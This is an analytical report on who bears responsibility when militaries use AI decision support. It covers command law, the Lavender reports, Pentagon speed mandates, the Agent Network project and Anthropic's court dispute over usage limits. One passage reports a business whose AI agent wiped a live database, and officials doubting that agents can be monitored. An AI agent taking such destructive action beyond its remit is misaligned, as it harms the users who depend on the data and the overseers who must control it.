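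AI can make more checks feasible. A commander whose software can compare this week's satellite image with last year's in seconds has less excuse for skipping the comparison than his predecessors did. Shanahan hopes that future tools will flag a target when a public map shows a school there, as at Minab. Lack of time is a weak defence for a commander striking a thousand targets a day if he set that pace himself and nothing compelled him to strike that day.

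Courts judge a commander on the information he had. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet forces were about to pursue him. A commander whose software showed him a false threat could make a similar argument, though he would have to explain what he did to check the threat.

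Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it governs autonomy in weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. An officer who uses Maven must still follow the law of war and his orders, but the directive doesn't specify how long he should spend on a recommendation.

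### Command responsibility and its limits

A commander who orders an unlawful attack can be guilty of a war crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, he can also be held responsible for crimes by his forces that he failed to prevent or punish. Protocol I, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out the rules. Under Article 86, superiors are not absolved of responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not do everything feasible to stop it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent grave breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them.

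Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a commander criminally responsible for crimes within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction when they result from his failure to control his forces properly. He must have known of the crimes or, in the circumstances, "should have known". Article 28 does not make him liable for every crime in his command. The Yugoslavia tribunal held, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, that superior responsibility is not strict liability, but that a superior may be liable if he had information that should have prompted him to ask more questions.

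How actively a commander must look for problems is less clear. Amnesty International argued in a legal brief that customary law punishes superiors who are on notice of crimes but does not require them to seek information. In 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court read "should have known" as requiring more, including active steps to find out what one's troops are doing. Under Amnesty's reading, a commander who never asks how his targeting software performs may be safer in court than one who asks and learns that it performs badly.

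Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor has to find a person under the commander who committed one. If a program labels a school as a barracks and an analyst honestly believes it, the analyst has not intentionally attacked civilians. There may then be no war crime for the commander to answer for, even if the state failed to take proper precautions.

Command responsibility also depends on whether the commander controls the forces involved. When senators pressed Cooper about civilian casualties in Iran, he attributed at least a dozen incidents to a partner's munitions, according to Missy Ryan, who chaired the Council on Foreign Relations panel. Command responsibility would not ordinarily make an American admiral liable for the acts of Israeli pilots, even in a joint campaign.

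Escalation raises the largest difficulty. Suppose planning software proposes destroying forty Iranian missile batteries in one night instead of over two weeks. Every battery is a lawful target and no civilians live nearby. The commander's staff warn him that Iran may take the attack for the start of an invasion and fire on desalination plants in the Gulf. He approves the plan because it is quicker, and Iran responds as his staff feared.

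He may have broken none of these rules. Article 57 required him to consider the civilian harm expected from his own attack, which on the usual reading does not include harm from the enemy's later retaliation. Command responsibility exists to repress serious violations of humanitarian law, and in this example only Iran committed one. But he contributed to the escalation, had a warning and could have chosen the slower plan. If his post obliged him to weigh the enemy's response, he deserves moral blame for ignoring it.

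Militaries can discipline commanders for this kind of conduct. In 1972 the US Air Force removed General John Lavelle from command because of strikes on North Vietnam that went beyond his rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire. Such rules can restrain escalation far more tightly than the law of war does. White House recordings later showed that President Nixon had wanted more aggressive strikes, so Lavelle's removal may also have shielded Nixon.

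### What CSET asks commanders to know

Holding commanders responsible for how they use AI advice requires a standard of proper use. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), CSET's report for commanders, offers one as a set of questions about a system's scope, its data and the people who work with it.

Scope means the tasks and conditions a system has been tested for. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may fail in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. A tool that suits one user can also mislead another. A trained intelligence officer may notice when a language model's summary leaves something out, but a senior commander without that background may not, so CSET warns against simply giving the commander the same tool.

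A commander should ask where the data came from, how often it is updated and what might be missing. Units with poor radios report less than others, and enemies plant false signals. The wording of a result can also mislead. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, an earlier version of the argument, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) contrast a screen that gives "a 90% chance of an uprising" with one that says unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. The second wording lets the commander ask how many cases there were and whether they resembled the current one.

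The questions about people concern how users interpret the output and whether stress or habit makes them too ready to accept it. CSET then makes five recommendations:

- Set criteria for when and where forces may use a system, and end its use if conditions change.
- Train operators, and make those involved in lethal operations pass an examination.
- Certify units regularly, using records of how the system has performed.
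- Appoint a "responsible AI" officer in each unit, much as units already have safety officers.
- Document errors and harms in a central repository, and consider publishing some of the reports.

These steps would make blame easier to assign. An investigator can find out whether a general let untrained staff use a targeting tool or kept it running after reports of errors, but she cannot see whether he exercised judgement. A commander who skipped the steps would also struggle to argue that a failure was unforeseeable.

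But a commander cannot do all of this alone. CSET acknowledges that he may lack access to the details of how a system works, or may not understand them. Somebody else also has to pay for the training and build the repository, and he cannot weigh options that the software never shows him. The report calls humans "the last line of defense", but they usually depend on safeguards that other people put in place earlier.

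### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an account of targeting in Gaza that challenges the view that commanders answer for how they use AI advice. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. According to the officers, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender after a manual check of several hundred names found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time.

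The Israeli military disputes this. In a statement that Probasco and colleagues quote, it describes Lavender as "a general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence sources. It denies that Lavender produces lists of people to attack and says analysts must examine each target independently.

Later accounts have described the figures less precisely. On the Council on Foreign Relations panel, Feldstein mentioned an error rate of about 10 per cent for AI-assisted strikes in Gaza. In +972's account, that figure was Lavender's error rate in identifying militants, so it does not measure how many strikes killed the wrong people.

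Both sides agree that a human approved the targets, but they dispute what that person did beforehand. If the military is right, its analysts did the checking that this view requires of commanders, and it can fairly hold them accountable for their mistakes. If +972's sources are right, a junior officer who had 20 seconds to review a target was responsible for the decision in name only, but someone senior had allowed the short reviews after learning that roughly one name in ten was wrong. That senior person was also planning attacks, and had far more time to think. Lawyers disagree about how to classify the war in Gaza, but this matters little here because commanders' duties apply in both international and non-international conflicts, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders*.

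The reports, if true, are compatible with the view that commanders answer for their use of AI, but they show that the officer working most directly with the system may be the wrong one to blame. The dispute is hard to resolve without records of how long the reviews took and how often officers rejected the AI's advice.

### The moral crumple zone

That officer may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over what the system did.

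A civilian example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had looked away from the road, but Uber had created a job in which a person watched a machine for hours and had to react within seconds when it failed.

Military work can also separate responsibility from control. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the computer handles the launch more safely, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. This seems fair enough while the computer works, but blaming the pilot would be hard to defend if a software error crashed the jet.

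Decision support could create the same problem by reducing the number of people who look at each target. According to a CSET study, a team of 20 using Maven in an exercise several years ago matched targeting work that required 2,000 people in 2003. Each member of the smaller team had a larger share of the decisions, and an investigator would have fewer people to blame, though the team may have been just as careful.

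Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, warns in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that commanders could also use AI to shield themselves from blame. A commander who trusts his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the software can say that he used the most advanced tool available. Hay wants leaders to question AI output in front of their subordinates to show junior officers that they may do so too.

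After the same bad strike, a general could blame the software while investigators blame the captain who clicked "approve". Even a finding of human error does not always lead to punishment. The Navy disciplined nobody in the *Vincennes* case. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) recounts that investigators found the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, and it links the crew's errors to poor preparation for reading ambiguous signals under stress.

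### When a commander can slow down or refuse

Those who hold commanders responsible reply that officers still have choices. A commander can demand a second source, order fewer strikes per night, refuse to approve a target or stop using a tool that keeps making mistakes. How realistic refusal is depends on the time he has, his rank and his reason.

Commanders often have more time to review targets than the daily strike totals suggest. Feldstein divided a day by about a thousand strikes and got roughly seventy seconds per decision (the exact figure is 86). But this assumes that one person reviewed every target in turn and that nobody had looked at them before. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that most fixed targets in Iran would have come from a list that Central Command had built over decades. They said that military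 lawyers would have scrutinized these targets and that people would have reviewed them again in the last day or two before a strike. A commander could have removed a radar station from that list at almost any point.

Commanders have less time to decide on moving targets. Shanahan said that if a missile launcher has just left its tunnel, the whole process may take less than ten minutes, and a delay may lead to deaths on the commander's own side. Colin Powell, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, advised commanders to decide with between 40 and 70 per cent of the information, because by the time they had more it could be too late. In the fastest cases, officers decide beforehand whether to let a weapon fire by itself. The Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can do this, but crews switch on that setting only under strict conditions. The officer who allows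 it cannot review each shot, but he can decide whether the ship is in enough danger to justify the risk.

Rank affects what an officer risks by refusing targets. A captain who rejects half the targets on her screen may be replaced by someone quicker. A three-star general can change the quota, though he also faces pressure. Shanahan said that in every American war, calls to find more targets begin after about two weeks, once forces have worked through the prepared list. He worries that this pressure leads to rubber-stamping, and he questions the value of hitting a thousand targets a day when ten well-chosen ones might be enough.

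Officers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but they have no similar right to refuse a lawful one because they think it will widen the war. A general who expects Iran to retaliate against the Gulf states can say so or propose a smaller operation, but if the president insists, he has to carry out the order or resign. It would be unfair to blame him for an escalation he argued against. He has a much weaker excuse if he saw the danger and kept quiet, or if the president left the choice to him.

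### Checking the results

Larry Lewis claimed that what matters most is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. He explained to O'Connor, for the *Newsweek* article of 26 November, that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI copying existing practice can repeat such errors faster. A military that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

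Lewis speaks from experience and does not cite a study, but his argument is persuasive. Cooper gives an assurance that humans decide, but without results it is hard to judge how well they decide. Feldstein did not know the error rate in the Iran war, and suggested that either it was classified or nobody had worked it out. Shanahan wants an after-action review to compare people working alone, machines working alone and the two together. The comparison would also allow a fairer judgment of the software, since people tend to expect perfection from machines and forget how often humans get targets wrong.

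Checking the results of a strike cannot replace care beforehand, because it comes too late for the people killed by the first mistake. The law does not treat the two as alternatives either. According to a ruling in the Case Matrix Network's collection, a commander who had reason to know that his subordinates were about to commit a crime cannot make up for inaction by punishing them later. But commanders can learn from early strikes what may go wrong in later ones, and a commander who has seen his software confuse schools with barracks can no longer call that error unforeseeable.

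That gives a careless commander a reason not to look, so the checking should not depend on the commander. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, told the same panel that the best practice is to have a different unit assess the damage from the one that carried out the strike. This independence matters more when Maven both proposes targets and processes the damage reports. Kreps recommends recording the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence for every AI-assisted recommendation, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision.

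Practice appears to fall well short of this. +972's sources said that, to save time, Israel had dropped its routine post-strike checks for junior militants marked by AI. According to Hehir's *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been involved. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson complains that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that would help prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

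To judge the risk of escalation, commanders would also have to check how Iran's leaders interpreted the strikes. A damage report can show that a radar station has stopped transmitting, but not whether those leaders took the strike for a limited raid or the start of an invasion. To find out, commanders would need intelligence on how Tehran had reacted to each wave of attacks, and enough time between waves to read it.

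## The view that defence institutions and suppliers answer for the pace they built

A commander can pause between waves of strikes to see how the enemy has reacted only if his orders, superiors and equipment allow it. People who blame institutions for escalation argue that by the time an officer sees a recommendation, others have already decided how fast the headquarters should work, which software it should use, how much testing that software needed and what the staff would be praised for. Those decisions set the conditions in which someone else approves a target, though most of the people who made them never see one.

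### Speed as an order

The Pentagon has put its choice of speed in writing. On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the attack on Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). It ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told officials to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". He acknowledged the risks but argued that those of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of using AI that does not quite do what people want.

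His reason was competition with other powers. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. The argument behind this slogan is serious. If China's forces could find and hit American ships faster than the Americans could respond, crews would die because officials in Washington had been cautious, and those officials would have to answer for the deaths too. An institution can therefore be responsible for the pace it chose even if that pace was right.

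Hegseth backed the aim with incentives:

- The department must be able to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and this ability is a primary criterion in future purchases.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes testing, evaluation and certification.
- The leaders of seven "pace-setting projects" must show progress every month, with cycle times as a focus of the reports.
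- Figures on usage and "mission impact" will mainly decide which AI efforts keep their funding.
- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources.

The first rule is hard to reconcile with CSET's advice to certify units using records of a system's past performance, because a model released last month has no such record. Testers could still do useful work in 30 days, but a board would have the power to waive their requirements.

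The unclassified text of Hegseth's memo contains nothing on how long a person should study a proposed target, who should check it or when a unit should stop using a faulty tool, though classified annexes may cover some of this. Under "responsible AI", he dealt with ideological bias in models and suppliers' limits on military use. The law of war and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons stayed in force, however, and the board cannot waive what Congress requires. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for programme managers by Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, discusses the memo alongside binding provisions of the defence act for 2026. Both congressional committees' versions of that act called for governance frameworks and teams to oversee models, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

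The memo probably explains little about the speed of the first strikes on Iran. Hegseth gave the projects six months to produce a first demonstration, and by then Maven and Central Command's target list were already in place. The pace in February came from years of earlier decisions under presidents of both parties. The memo does show what the department's leadership wanted its people to care about when the war began.

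### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of the seven projects, on 25 June, during the short lull that followed the memorandum with Iran. It uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with limited supervision, to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously. The agents turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The main suppliers are Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, and the partners are the Pacific, Southern and European commands. Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, is not a partner, so nothing so far connects the project to strikes there.

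Officials promised rigorous testing and oversight. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision, and the launch announcement says the network doesn't select or strike targets on its own. But MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the network's first uses include "predictive targeting" and that its agents will recommend courses of action, so they will also leave others out.

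Some insiders doubt that the department can supervise what it is building. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official from outside the programme praised letting staff build their own agents, but conceded that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and thought it nearly impossible to govern them all. Illia Pashkov, who runs a company in the field, told the outlet about a business whose agent had wiped a live database. He worries most about a confident agent with no "logbook" and no "human who owns the call".

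One anonymous official's opinion is weak evidence about a large programme, but it is relevant to whether the department's leaders could have foreseen a failure. If the department keeps adding agents faster than it can monitor them, its leaders will struggle to claim that a later monitoring failure surprised them.

### The triage trap

Six days after Hegseth signed his memo, an Army Reserve officer published a warning about where such a policy could lead. Eli Talbert is a data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes how a commander can lose a choice without noticing. The process runs roughly as follows:

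1. Sensors and databases yield more possible targets than a staff can examine.
2. Software ranks them and passes the highest-scoring ones upwards.
3. The others drop out of sight, along with rival readings of the evidence and, often, the option of not striking.
4. The commander chooses among what remains. If only one option remains, he can approve it or reject it.

Suppose a commander wants to blind the air defences along a stretch of coast, and his screen shows three radar stations that aircraft could bomb tonight. He picks the one farthest from any village. He may have thought hard and chosen the best of the three, but jamming the radars or waiting a day might have served his purpose with less risk of provoking the enemy. The software showed neither option because it ranks sites to strike. Restraint is especially easy to overlook this way, since a target database has no entry for it. Talbert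 warns that AI recommendations can lead to strikes that a commander would otherwise have skipped.

In automation bias, by contrast, the person can see evidence against the machine's answer but gives it too little weight. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries trusted automated threat classifications over contradictory human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Talbert acknowledges that this was not a case of the triage trap, because the contrary evidence was visible. Training people to be sceptical of the computer might have helped the Patriot crews, but it can't reveal options that the software has already filtered out. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when software must present rival hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

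The difference also affects who is to blame. A Patriot officer had the information he needed to doubt the computer, but the commander on the coast did not see the milder options, so it is harder to say that he could have foreseen the result or done otherwise. The people who decided what the software would rank, and those who accepted it without asking about alternatives, had a better chance to prevent the error. The commander still bears some blame, because he knows that the intelligence he sees has been filtered and, when there is time, he can easily ask what was removed.

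Human staffs have always filtered options too, but a program is likely to reject the same kinds of options every time, and an enemy can learn the pattern. Talbert recalls a training exercise in which software watching hotel cameras lost a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. The software then ranked that camera's feed below others. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the man by his uneven walk. The mistake could be corrected because someone had kept the footage and had time to look at it.

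Talbert's evidence consists of that anecdote, press accounts of Chinese exercises with decoys, and the disputed reports about Lavender. He describes a plausible mechanism but has not measured how often it occurs, and nobody has publicly shown that it caused any particular strike on Iran.

Talbert blames institutions more than software. The case for speed easily prevails, he writes, "when every metric rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation". Hegseth's metrics nearly fit that description, though "mission impact" could in principle include whether a decision turned out well. Talbert proposes that different people find the target and authorise the strike, and that analysts record their own judgement before they see the software's confidence score. He also wants the decision-maker to give a one-sentence reason for each strike. Questioning a target should, in his view, be as easy as approving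 it, because people will tend to approve if that takes one click and a challenge takes five. He would relax these rules for missile defence, where seconds matter, and keep them for deliberate strikes with a high risk of escalation.

A commander could impose the one-sentence rule immediately, but he cannot redesign the screen and may not have enough people to split the work of finding and approving. Those changes depend on the department and its suppliers.

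### The people between developers and users

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, use the term "integrators" for the people who fit the software into a headquarters, including project managers, interface specialists, lawyers and systems engineers. Developers tend to understand the software but not war or politics, while users tend to have the opposite problem, so integrators explain each group to the other. They also test the system before it enters service, teach users to read its output and plan for shutting it down. The paper is about decisions on whether to resort to force, not targeting, but much of its argument carries over because targeting software also has to fit into existing staff procedures.

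Integration can fail because users want something simpler than the task allows. In an American trial of planning software in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter their plans and avoided the tool's more flexible method. An integrator who agrees to such a request may remove the detail that would have revealed a mistake. The false report on a Chinese ship, if the press account is accurate, may have involved a related failure, since its format hid how an analyst had produced it.

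Integrators can also fail because they are outranked. A president or a general can overrule them and can dismiss those on temporary contracts, so they may learn to keep their worries to themselves. Sometimes nobody does the integrator's job. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed an imminent operation in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but an official's phone had stored the wrong number under a familiar name, and no specialist had examined whether such phones were a safe place to plan an attack.

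Müller and colleagues derive ten "pillars" from these risks, which are duties running from the first planning meeting to an emergency shutdown. The first is to ask whether the system should do the job at all, and to say so if it should not. Integrators should also record the system's known weaknesses, log its inputs and outputs, and require several people to verify its advice independently before anyone uses it to launch an attack. The duty most relevant to escalation applies when two rival states may both be using AI. Integrators might then add "action rate limiters", which slow one side's responses so that the systems do not drive each other towards war.

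The pillars come from their authors' experience of advising technical experts, and no military has published a trial of them in decisions about war. Müller and colleagues also point out that hardly any training exists for this work. It would be harsh to blame an engineer for lacking training that is so rarely offered. The institution that gave her a safety-critical job without it is a better candidate for blame. It is a separate question whether she should formally take on responsibility for the system's output, an arrangement called proxy responsibility.

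In the US military, the Chief Digital and AI Office appears to lead integration. In November, Soldier Systems Daily (2026) carried the announcement that it is now the Super Intelligence Office. Hegseth ordered the office to set targets for "deployment velocity" and to rank AI projects by speed and impact. The officials best placed to warn that a system is not ready must therefore also report on how quickly it enters service. Hegseth also told each combatant command to appoint an "AI Integration Lead", but he described the job as developing AI together with new ways of fighting and did not mention a power to stop anything.

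This is the strongest reason to hold Hegseth responsible. He had authority over these arrangements and time to consider them, and he wrote that he was accepting a risk. It is much less certain whether that risk led to escalation.

### What suppliers could foresee and control

Suppliers can't plausibly say they didn't know what the speed was for, because they advertise its purpose. The day before Hegseth signed his memo, the American company Scale AI published *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a pitch for military agents that plan and act "at speeds no human staff can match". It compares the advantage to making three chess moves for each one the opponent makes. Tadross and Jonker expect this to deter war, and it might. But an opponent who expects to fall behind also has a reason to strike first, or to hand more decisions to machines. Strategists have worried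 about this kind of pressure since the early nuclear age, so a company that sells speed as a military advantage can reasonably foresee it, though it could not have foreseen the day Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz.

A supplier has considerable control over its product but very little over the war. Its engineers can shape how software ranks targets, whether it shows alternatives and how much it records. They don't decide whether to attack Iran or how many strikes to launch each night. The customer also makes some of the design choices, and Larry Lewis complained that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent harm. Still, a company can offer such features unasked and tell the customer about weaknesses it has found.

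Trials after the Second World War similarly suggest that supplying a war does not by itself make someone criminally responsible for starting it, but that knowledge and control matter when the customer commits crimes. American tribunals at Nuremberg acquitted the industrialists of Krupp and IG Farben of waging aggressive war, although their firms had armed and supplied Germany. In 1946, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy because they had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz knowing what the SS used it for, but acquitted their technician, who had no power over the sales. Nothing publicly known about Palantir or Anthropic resembles Tesch's conduct.

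Companies sometimes reply that if they refused a contract, a competitor would take it. There is some support for this, since Palantir took over Project Maven after Google left. The argument weakens the claim that any one supplier made the difference. But a supplier is still responsible for what it chose to build, just as a lookout is still guilty even if the gang could have found another.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

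Anthropic, a supplier with a $200 million Pentagon contract, tried to keep some control in 2026. It was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. Judges wrote in an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), that military use of Claude began in 2024. In a later court petition, Anthropic said it began in March 2025, under a usage policy written for the government.

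According to that petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic said it kept these two because Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, according to a judge's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

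Hegseth had already set out his position in a January memo. He wrote that the department must use models free from supplier policies "that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in court, defends this position more fully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because elected leaders, unlike company executives, answer to the public for a war.

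On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and the Pentagon's information chief then gave the department 180 days to remove it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the first designation. The statute behind it requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not qualify. She called the government's evidence "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also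 found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case on 25 September. The statute in that case refers to "any person" who might manipulate how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised national security functions. He saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

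Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the judges would probably grant it because since 2018 they had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. For now the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

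### Would the limits have restrained a war?

Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans, did not cover AI decision support against Iran, because officers still approve the targets and the targets, such as air defences, are Iranian. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits, Claude could still have done everything the press says it did in Maven. The dispute therefore has little bearing on who is responsible for the escalation with Iran. The ban on autonomous weapons could matter more in a later crisis, if machines began returning fire before anyone had judged what the first shot meant.

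Other contract terms could directly affect the pace of a war, such as requiring the customer to keep logs, show commanders alternative options or suspend a tool after a grave error. Anthropic's two red lines included none of these terms. If supplying decision support makes a company partly responsible for the pace of a war, Anthropic shares that responsibility for the period when the military used Claude, despite its stand on other uses.

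The companies that stayed are in a similar position, depending on what they supply. On 31 August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Hegseth intends the portal for some three million staff. Many of them will use it for office work, so a company's presence there is not evidence that its model helped choose targets.

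The Pentagon's victory also weakens any later complaint that a supplier should have stopped a particular use, because the department insisted on deciding every lawful use by itself. Lawfulness is a weak safeguard against escalation, since lawful strikes can also widen a war. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They were explaining why the Pentagon might distrust one supplier, but the models replacing Claude are also large language models. If unpredictability is a known risk of the technology, officials who rush the next version into service can foresee it too.

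### Does spreading the blame let the decider off?

Critics of this approach think it helps leaders avoid responsibility. If Hegseth's metrics, Palantir's interface and an overworked integrator are all partly to blame, a president can point to each of them in turn. There is also a democratic worry, close to Thayer's, that companies that accept responsibility for a war may start to expect a say in it.

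The usual reply is that blaming one party does not reduce the blame on another. If a man sells a gun to someone he knows is planning a murder, the seller's guilt does not make the killer less guilty. The objection treats guilt like compensation, which a court can divide between several defendants so that each pays less. On this view, Hegseth's choice of what to measure does not reduce Trump's responsibility for ordering the attack on Iran.

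Another person's conduct can still reduce someone's blame by depriving him of information or a real choice. The commander who never saw the milder options is less to blame for that reason, even if nobody else was at fault. This does little to reduce the blame of a president who had weeks to ask for more options.

Blame has no fixed total, but an inquiry has only so many months to investigate, and a finding that "the system" failed can end with no one losing a job. The remedy is to tie each charge to a decision and a person, such as the official who waived a test or the manager who knew about a fault and shipped the software anyway. Hegseth made part of this easier by giving each of his seven projects a single accountable leader. But his memo does not require the Barrier Removal Board to publish what it waives, so an investigator may never learn which safeguards a unit lacked when it went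 to war.

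## The view that blame is lost unless it is assigned in advance

An investigator might find nobody to blame for a war because records are missing. Some philosophers think this could happen even with complete records, because AI can contribute to a terrible mistake that no person deserves blame for. Mitja Sienknecht, a researcher at European University Viadrina in Germany, wants to prevent this by having people take on responsibility for an AI system's output before a government uses it to decide whether to fight.

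### How a responsibility gap arises

Suppose a defence minister orders an air strike on a neighbouring country's missile brigade because he believes it is about to attack. In fact the brigade was on an exercise. The neighbour retaliates, and the war kills thousands of people. In this invented case, four people had a part in the mistake:

- An integrator fitted warning software into the ministry's briefing system a year earlier. He tested it on records of past crises and it did well, but none of them involved an exercise this large.
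- An analyst ran the software on the day, and it put the chance of an attack within 48 hours at 85 per cent. She checked that the satellite images were recent and did show missiles leaving their shelters, then passed the figure on.
- A commander asked her staff whether they agreed. They did, though they had all seen the same figure. She told the minister that waiting could cost the air force its runways.
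- The minister had five hours. He asked whether the figure was reliable, heard that the software had passed its tests, and signed the order.

The argument for a responsibility gap works by elimination. The software contributed to the mistake, but it is not a moral agent, so nobody can fairly blame it. That leaves the people, but they could not see how the software had reached its figure. It had learned from thousands of examples how to weigh fuel trucks against radio traffic, and even its developers might be unable to explain why it gave 85 per cent instead of 40. Each person also contributed only a little to the result. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find one who is responsible for the whole, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. Sienknecht combines these points in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* to argue that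 no individual can bear responsibility for the machine's output.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) traces this idea to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. When an ordinary machine fails, people blame its designers or operators, who control how it behaves. Matthias argued that this no longer works once a machine learns from experience and does things that nobody programmed. In his view, society must then either give up such machines or accept some harms that nobody answers for.

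Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He considered blaming the programmer, the commander who sends the weapon out and the machine itself, and found each option either unfair or pointless. Since he thought a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

### When the system only advises

Sparrow's argument is weaker when software only advises, since the hypothetical minister decided to attack and could have refused. According to an article published by AIhub, accountability can also be lost when autonomous systems act before people can intervene, but the minister had five hours. He controlled the order, so any gap in accountability has to come from what he could not know about the advice behind it.

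Software can influence a decision without making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by how they order results.

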